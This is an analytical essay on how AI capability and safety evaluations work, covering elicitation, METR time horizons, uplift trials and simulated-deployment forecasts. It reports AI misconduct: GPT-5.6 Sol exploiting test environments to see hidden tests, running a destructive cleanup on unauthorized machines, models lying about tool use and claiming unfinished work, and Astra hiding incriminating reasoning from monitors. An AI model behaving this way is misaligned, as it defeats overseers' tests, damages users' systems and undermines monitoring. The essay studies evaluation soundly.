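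Several evaluation settings can make a model look less capable than it is. The model may do better with more reasoning effort or more attempts. Providers can serve the same model with a shorter context window or in a compressed form that performs worse. If safeguards are on, a refusal may be mistaken for inability. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to record these settings and to read transcripts, especially of failed runs, for misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.

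Reading the transcripts of failed tasks is probably the most useful of these practices for assessing claims of inability. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the transcripts show that refusals or broken tools caused 25 of its 60 failures. Only the other 35 failures are evidence of inability, and without the refusals and broken tools the model could have scored anywhere from 40% to 65%.

The guidance mostly leaves agentic evaluations, in which a model works through many steps with tools, to other documents. Many of its recommendations apply to these evaluations too, but it omits some topics, including the choice of scaffolding, which accounted for the difference in the Naptime example. This limits its use for claims about cyberattacks or automated research, which depend heavily on agentic evaluations.

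Developers vary widely in what they disclose about elicitation. A late 2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists methods reported by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, such as extra attempts, tools and scaffolding. It lists none for the models it covers from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 named custom training among its methods but didn't specify which evaluations used it. A low score on one of the card's evaluations might therefore mean that the model lacked the ability or that nobody had trained it to show what it could do.

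### Safety margins and easier tests

The main reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a developer does not need to know a model's exact ceiling. It needs only good reason to think that the ceiling is below the level at which the ability becomes dangerous:

measured ability + largest plausible gain from better elicitation < dangerous level

Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies explicitly relied on this kind of gap, called a safety buffer. In the Naptime case, the gain was 66 percentage points with a single attempt and 95 with several. If the buffer had to cover gains that large, almost any score above zero would rule out a claim that the model cannot do the task.

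Margins are more useful when a model is clearly far from being dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to automating AI research and to copying itself and spreading without permission. Even if better elicitation had tripled the top of that interval, it would have reached 17.5 hours, or about two days of work. That is far shorter than a research program that takes a skilled team months, but someone still has to decide what length of task a model must be able to complete to count as dangerous.

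Barnett and Thiergart object that a single advance could produce both the warning sign and the dangerous ability. This objection, like their doubts about the size of the gap, is strongest when a developer uses results from a current model to approve a future one. For a model that already exists, the margin has to cover only what better elicitation might add. Past gains give some idea of how much that is, and the fourteenfold gain from Naptime suggests the margin would need to be large.

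Evaluators can also make failure informative by using a test that is easier than the real task. For example, a model capable of a dangerous task might pass an easier prerequisite 95% of the time, and an incapable model 40% of the time. A failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.60, or 0.083, which divides the odds that the model is capable of the dangerous task by 12. On a full-scale version of the task, a capable model might succeed only 30% of the time and an incapable one never. A failure there would have a likelihood ratio of 0.70 and reduce the odds by only 30%.

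Passing the easy test only raises the odds that a model has the capability by a factor of 2.4. Poor elicitation also makes a failure much weaker evidence of inability. If the setup prevents either kind of model from passing in four runs out of ten, the likelihood ratio for a failure rises from 0.083 to 0.57. Once models routinely pass, the test no longer supports claims of inability, and evaluators need a harder one.

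### How success rates become a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model should complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the expert's.

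METR starts with a suite of about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If a task has no such times, researchers estimate its length. METR then elicits a model's abilities on a small development set, runs the model several times on each task in a separate test set, and marks each run as a pass or a failure.

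The next step is to fit a curve. METR (2026) explains the calculation in a post of 20 March on its modeling assumptions. The model's success rate p on a task of length t satisfies

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(log h − log t)

Equivalently, the odds of success are (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and it gives each task less weight if the suite contains many similar ones. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on many random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

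Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These values imply a slope of about 0.6 and the following success rates.

| Time a human expert needs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model cannot complete tasks longer than 12 hours. A claim of inability would require the task length at which success becomes very rare. On this curve, the success rate falls to 1% only at about 25,000 hours, which is more than 12 years of full-time work. The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so that figure is not credible, and the data do little to constrain the part of the curve that matters for a claim of inability.

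A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the dangerous task resembles those the model always completes, the average greatly understates the model's ability to do it.

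### The March correction and other modeling choices

Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The fitting procedure used a common technique called regularization, which in this case penalized steep slopes. On a shallower curve, success declines more slowly beyond the tasks that a strong model usually completes, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task.

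Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks. From this same result, a slope of 1 gives a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and a slope of 0.9 gives 13.6 hours. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

The post then tests choices that had reasonable alternatives, as opposed to mistakes. All figures below are for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on assumptions.

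| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | About 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjustment for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, crediting the model with more successes oddly shortens its horizon by three hours. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. A few failures on tasks lasting minutes therefore raise the model's predicted success rate on tasks lasting a day, which lengthens the estimated horizon.

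The third row reflects the model's strong results on RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the difference mostly reflects how sensitive the result is to a few tasks.

The adjustment in the last two rows accounts for noise in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest times in such a set are likely to be overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. When METR released the suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

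Most of these alternatives lower the horizon, but one reanalysis raises it, so the published figures may be too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November, accounted for the people who attempted tasks and failed, whom METR's averages leave out. Tasks that some people failed are harder than the successful times indicate, and including the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

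The same reanalysis found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Time horizons are therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model is below a fixed limit, which is what a claim of inability requires.

### Three horizons for one model

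In June 2026, the treatment of cheating mattered more than any choice of curve. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with its standard scaffolding. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

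| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ because each way of handling cheating measures something different in the same runs. Counting cheating as failure credits the model only for the legitimate solutions it produced. A model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly, so this can understate its ability.

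Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as its other results suggest. Doing so also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. Counting those attempts as successes measures the model's ability to pass by any means. That would be the wrong measure of software engineering skill, but finding and using a flaw in a test environment is a skill that would be useful in a cyberattack.

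METR's standard treatment errs on the less cautious side when a developer wants to argue that a model lacks an ability. Closing the loophole and running the task again would be better than any of the three treatments. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might recover some of the missing evidence.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

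The conclusion may well be right, but it is extrapolated from a trend rather than based on a measured upper bound. The trend is evidence against an enormous jump only if progress stays fairly smooth, and whether it does is one of the things capability evaluations are supposed to check.

### When the tasks run out

Sol was already near the limit of what the task suite could measure, and cheating made this problem worse. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build, and timing human experts on them is even more expensive.

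METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

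Such tasks matter because the older suite is cleaner than real work. Its tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow and results a program can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours even on METR's strictest count, so tests made of clean tasks do seem easier than this research. A model that fails clean tasks will therefore probably fail messy ones, which supports claims of inability, but models now pass too many clean tasks for this argument to be of much use.

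The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Anyone claiming that a model cannot automate research would have to identify which parts it cannot do and show that nobody could work around those limits.

### Trials with human participants

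For weapons, evaluators often need to know whether a model would help a person succeed, which they cannot learn by testing the model on its own. A human uplift trial is closer to the real threat because it includes obstacles that written tests miss, such as clumsy handling, contaminated samples and advice that the user misunderstands. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes advice on designing such studies.

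Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work in biology. Four of the 77 participants with access to language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The main comparison therefore depends on nine people.

A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as one that would let a quarter of novices finish, but it does not rule out a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial of this size would detect that doubling little more than one time in four. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 320 people in each group.

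In a further analysis, the same team estimated that the models multiplied success by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The interval includes a modest hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling of success. A developer who wants to claim that a model gives novices no important help has to show that even a 2.62-fold increase in success would be tolerable.

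The participants were novices, so the result is weak evidence about people with laboratory training, who may ask better questions and recognize bad answers. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be roughly eleven times longer by September 2026. Software skill is a poor predictor of usefulness in a laboratory, but a change that large is enough reason not to apply the result to a current model without new evidence.

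### When a developer cannot exclude a capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level. The case for release then had to depend on the safeguards, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

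A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability reverses the usual burden of proof. It will sometimes restrict a harmless model, which hinders legitimate users such as the security teams who defend networks. But a developer that waits for a demonstrated capability will release some dangerous models because its elicitation was too poor to reveal what they can do. When the potential harm is very large, releasing a dangerous model is usually a worse mistake than restricting a harmless one.

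In practice, however, the phrase has to mean that the remaining margin is too thin to rely on, and deciding when a margin is too thin takes judgment. The phrase cannot be taken literally, because if Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests alone never give an upper bound on capability, no developer can strictly rule out any capability in any model. METR's measurements of Sol did not exclude a very long horizon either, but METR thought the other evidence was strong enough to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

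Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, and it made a separate finding on each for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Separate findings make sense because the two claims need different evidence. A trial in which novices follow established laboratory procedures provides evidence about the first threshold but very little about the second, which concerns help with work that nobody has done before. For novel weapons, evaluators also have no completed example they can use to check whether a stand-in task is a good one.

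OpenAI also rated its next models separately for each risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the November 2026 system card, reports that the company rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry. For AI self-improvement, it rated Astra High and Sol below High. Thezvi doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating for biology but is not confident that they don't. That view supports OpenAI's choice of High if ratings follow the best estimate, but a developer applying the rule that OpenAI used for Astra's cyber abilities in August might have treated both models as Critical for biology.

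## Predicting behavior in real use before release

Capability ratings describe the worst a model could do. How often a released product will misbehave also depends on who uses it, what they ask for and which safeguards are running. An evaluator who includes assumptions about these factors in the calculation, instead of only listing them, can see which ones affect the estimate most.

### How the mix of requests changes the failure rate

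Suppose an evaluator divides all use of a system into kinds, such as ordinary questions, coding tasks and hostile requests. The failure rate after release is then a weighted average:

deployed failure rate = sum over all kinds of use of (share of traffic × failure rate)

Tests can estimate the failure rates. The shares of traffic are deployment assumptions.

Take a system that fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and 5% of hostile ones. If 0.1% of requests are hostile, the total is

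0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00006

or 6 failures per 100,000 requests. If 1% are hostile, it is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00051

or 51 per 100,000. The failure rate is about 8.5 times higher, although the model and its test results are the same. To offset the extra hostile traffic, the developer would have to cut the failure rate on hostile requests from 5% to 0.5%.

In the first case, hostile requests are one in a thousand but cause five-sixths of the failures. If the ordinary failure rate is twice what the evaluator estimated, the true total is 7 failures per 100,000 requests instead of 6. If hostile requests are twice as common as estimated, the total is 11.

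The hostile share is also hard to measure, because false alarms outnumber the real cases. With the error rates of Anthropic's self-assessment method, a tenfold increase in harmful conversations, from 0.1% to 1% of the total, would raise the number of flags by only 64%. Even a perfect measurement of past traffic could mislead, since a more capable model may attract people who had no use for the old one.

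*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. In the example, 10 million requests would produce about 600 failures with the smaller share of hostile requests and 5,100 with the larger one.

The same paper shows how much such totals depend on the definition of failure. On a shared set of 90 prompts, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time, much more often than GPT-OSS. An evaluator who counted only gibberish would therefore prefer Gemma, and counting only missing refusals would reverse that preference. Multiplying either rate by a product's total traffic would be a mistake, because the rates apply only to requests like those 90 prompts.

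A large change in one kind of use may not show up in the overall rate. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm. *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports that 9.9% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. Online experiments showed no such increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. One possible explanation is that such conversations are rare. If they made up one in 10,000, the increase would still matter to the people having them, but it would add less than one bad reply per 100,000 overall. An experiment would then need nearly two million conversations with each model to detect it reliably.

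### Which version of the product the number describes

Each failure rate in the sum belongs to a particular configuration, which includes the system prompt, the tools the model can use and the safeguards around it. With safeguards on, the rate is

product's failure rate = model's failure rate × share of failures that the safeguards miss

If a model fails on 5% of hostile requests and a filter misses a tenth of those failures, the product has a failure rate of 0.5%. A product with no filter has the same rate if its model fails on 0.5% of hostile requests. The two products look equally safe, but the first will fail ten times as often if someone gets around its filter.

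In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. They found that most companies reported only one or the other. They illustrated their argument by testing four models from 2024 on chemistry knowledge and on compliance with dangerous requests.

| Model | Chemistry knowledge | Dangerous requests answered |
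|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The knowledge test does not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance test barely distinguishes o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 would probably be the more dangerous of those two without its refusals. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured knowledge by asking the released models harmless questions. A developer can test the version without safeguards directly.

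OpenAI runs its tests with difficult prompts on the model without system-level safeguards, but it tested GPT-6 Astra's behavior toward users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. Each choice suits its purpose, since the first tests the model itself and the second comes closer to what teenagers would encounter, but readers cannot combine results from the two configurations into one failure rate.

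The amount of reasoning the model does is another setting. For the August update, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest, to get an upper bound. Running safety tests at the lowest setting is reasonable for estimating an average, but it can miss failures that occur mainly at high settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that Sol took unauthorized actions in coding tasks more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest settings, which OpenAI staff commonly use. The July and August versions of Sol were also in use at the same time in different products, so the name "Sol" did not identify which version a test covered.

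Testing each component separately is not enough. *RADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole systems, gives the example of a router that chooses which model handles each request. The router may choose well on average but send the most dangerous requests to the cheapest model. *RADE* recommends testing the complete system on a sample of real traffic, plus sets of hostile, unusual and high-severity requests.

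Even a test of the whole product can go out of date quickly. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. On 29 September it added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A failure rate estimated from chatbot conversations would not cover an agent that works continuously.

### Replaying past conversations

Simulated deployment replaces assumptions about the mix of requests with a sample of real ones. Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

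1. **Sample past conversations.** The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate the reply.** The unreleased model answers the message in an environment that imitates the product.
3. **Audit the replies.** An automated system looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
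4. **Freeze the estimates.** The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grader for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Compare after release.** The team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

A random sample of past conversations contains each kind of request about as often as real traffic does. If 2% of past messages ask for medical advice, about 2% of the sample will too, and nobody has to define that category or estimate its size. The estimate still depends on future conversations resembling past ones. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

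Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but a forecast can match the later measurement while both are wrong, because the graders can make the same mistakes both times. Many of the behaviors in the study occurred fewer than 20 times per 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would add about 10 per 100,000 to each of those rates.

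The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the latest of the four, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others were forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done.

### How accurate the forecasts were

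The table gives six of the 20 results, in flagged replies per 100,000. The second column gives the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2. This rate serves as a simple forecast that assumes no change between models.

| Behavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
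| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the strongest evidence for the method. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute these results to the GPT-5.4 study, but their paper pools three launches, and only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4.

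In three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong, they gave no prediction because every model had a perfect score on the extremism test. It is fair to count these as failures, since a test that every model passes is useless for forecasting, but they are easy to fix with harder prompts. In the other ten cases, the two methods disagreed only twice, and the simulation was right both times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

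Across all three launches and 20 categories, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat the previous model's rates.

### Where the forecasts failed

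Before seeing the results, the team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. It scored each forecast rate p against the K flagged replies among N real ones:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

Lower scores are better. The formula heavily penalizes a forecast near zero for something that happens regularly. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66).

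A few common behaviors dominate that average. Compared with assuming no change, the simulation did worse on fabricated facts and better on lying about tools, and the loss was slightly larger than the gain. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is no better than assuming no change, but a developer also cannot claim that it is better.

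Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are the cases a developer most needs to predict. But the no-change forecast is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in all 11, so the comparison favors the simulation. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will change this much.

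The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. It also predicted that the rate would fall far below the previous model's, but the rate tripled.

Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and it is also worrying that all nine were too low. Multiplying every forecast by 3.6 would have put it at or above the actual rate in 19 categories. This suggests a rough safety margin for similar forecasts, but it is based on only one launch, and OpenAI has since changed its method.

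The timing of the forecasts also limits what they prove. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have fitted the second set to the results, but that set came too late to inform the release decision.

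The March forecasts did not significantly beat either baseline (p = 0.64 against the previous model's rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts). The April forecasts did significantly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the team found errors in both baselines and corrected them, although this made its own method look worse. The April p-value then rose to 0.047, and the team says readers should not treat that result as confirmatory.

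The study also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic from employees, enterprise customers, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the interface for outside developers, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to use a temporary chat or opt out of data use. If so, the sample contains too few hostile requests, which caused most of the failures in the earlier example. Checking the forecasts after release cannot reveal this problem, because the real conversations used for comparison went through the same filter.

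### Errors from the test environment and from changing traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because users start sending different requests. To separate these causes, the team ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. The requests were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the actual rate came mainly from the environment. The effect of changing traffic is the difference between this run and the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations. The two errors multiply:

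forecast/actual rate = (forecast/rate on new traffic in simulation) × (rate on new traffic in simulation/actual rate)

They can also cancel out. If old traffic doubles the forecast and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was that it ran the model with different software in the simulation and in the product, a mismatch it has since fixed.

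This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do. But the result comes from successive versions of one chatbot released a few months apart, and traffic probably changed little between releases. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

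Within each model's time in service, rates for the typical category also varied more from week to week than they changed from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain some of this. A single forecast for a whole deployment therefore averages quite different weeks. The finding also suggests sampling only the latest conversations, whereas the study drew on longer periods.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

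Replaying a conversation is harder when the model also takes actions. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and contact other computers. By the time of the test, the files will have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second model play the part of the tools. When the agent tries to run a command, this model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It has four aids:

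- the original session, so that an identical command can get an identical response, including any error message
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run some commands for real
- a database of past commands and responses
- read-only access to network services

The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. The judge model did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all four. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, OpenAI reports 42%.

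A simulation's ability to fool a judge is only indirect evidence that it will give the right rate of misbehavior. A better check is to replay a model's own sessions and compare the simulated rate with the real one. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the two rates as just about within the error bars.

The simulator is probably least reliable when the new model behaves very differently from the old one, because the original session then helps little. New kinds of misbehavior may appear in exactly those sessions. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code.

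For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehavior in coding sessions than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring of OpenAI's staff use found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. The agreement between forecast and outcome is useful evidence, but some of the replayed sessions came from staff use of an earlier version of Sol. A developer would not have such sessions for a model that nobody has used.

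OpenAI later simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, and its monitor flagged about half as much higher-severity misbehavior as it did for Sol. Some of that difference may come from misbehavior the monitor missed, because OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there.

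### Simulated deployment with public data

Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When two models were compared, the one forecast to misbehave more did so 63.9% of the time; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

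*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) analyzes this version in more detail and for more models. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were roughly 37 times larger for six behaviors involving tools and longer tasks than for the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so it contains little that resembles the work people now give agents.

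An advantage of public data is that anyone can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because ordinary conversations are informative about serious risks or because both methods mostly measure how good a model is in general.

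An average error of 2.44 is small enough for an outside evaluator to tell a common problem from a rare one, but too large to show that a model meets a specific limit unless its forecast rate is far below that limit.

### How rare a behavior the method can find

OpenAI's web page puts the rarest behavior that the method can detect at 1 in 200,000 messages, while the paper gives a limit of about 1 in 35,000 for a new kind of misbehavior.

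The web page does not explain its figure, but it matches an average of one case in a sample of 200,000 replies. OpenAI had about that many conversations for each model before GPT-5.4. At this rate, such a sample has a 37% chance of containing no cases, so "detect" overstates what the method can do at this limit. Even if the sample contains one case, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 8 million at 95% confidence.

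The paper's limit follows from a stricter rule. The team assumed that its audit would detect any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample. It allowed for up to ten such behaviors and wanted at most a 5% chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times. To meet that target, each behavior must appear about 20 times on average, which is 20 in 700,000, or 1 in 35,000. A behavior at the web page's limit would have about a 1 in 300 chance of appearing at least ten times in that sample.

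However, the paper's limit applies to the audit of real use, because the 700,000 conversations took place after GPT-5.4's release. If the simulation before release used each of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations once, the same rule would give a limit of about 1 in 10,000. A behavior just below that limit could occur up to 1,000 times in 10 million replies, and the pre-release audit would be unlikely to catch it.

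All these limits also assume that the audit recognizes a new behavior when one appears in the data. The only evidence for this comes from calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The team found that its audit would have caught the hacking before release, but it ran that test afterward, on a behavior that was fairly common and already known.

OpenAI acknowledges that simulated deployment cannot replace red teaming and other tests for rare, severe harms.

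### Scoring the forecasts after release

The method's most valuable feature may be that other people can check its predictions after release. A score on a set of difficult prompts is not a specific prediction about real use, so later evidence cannot prove it wrong. Williams and colleagues argue that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses."

OpenAI now uses the method in its system cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. This figure is for the model alone, so users should see fewer violations if the other safeguards work. OpenAI also predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad replies about mental health.

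To predict these changes, OpenAI compared Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates rather than GPT-5.5's actual rates, so errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out. This is sensible, but an environment that suppresses a behavior in only one of the models would still distort the comparison.

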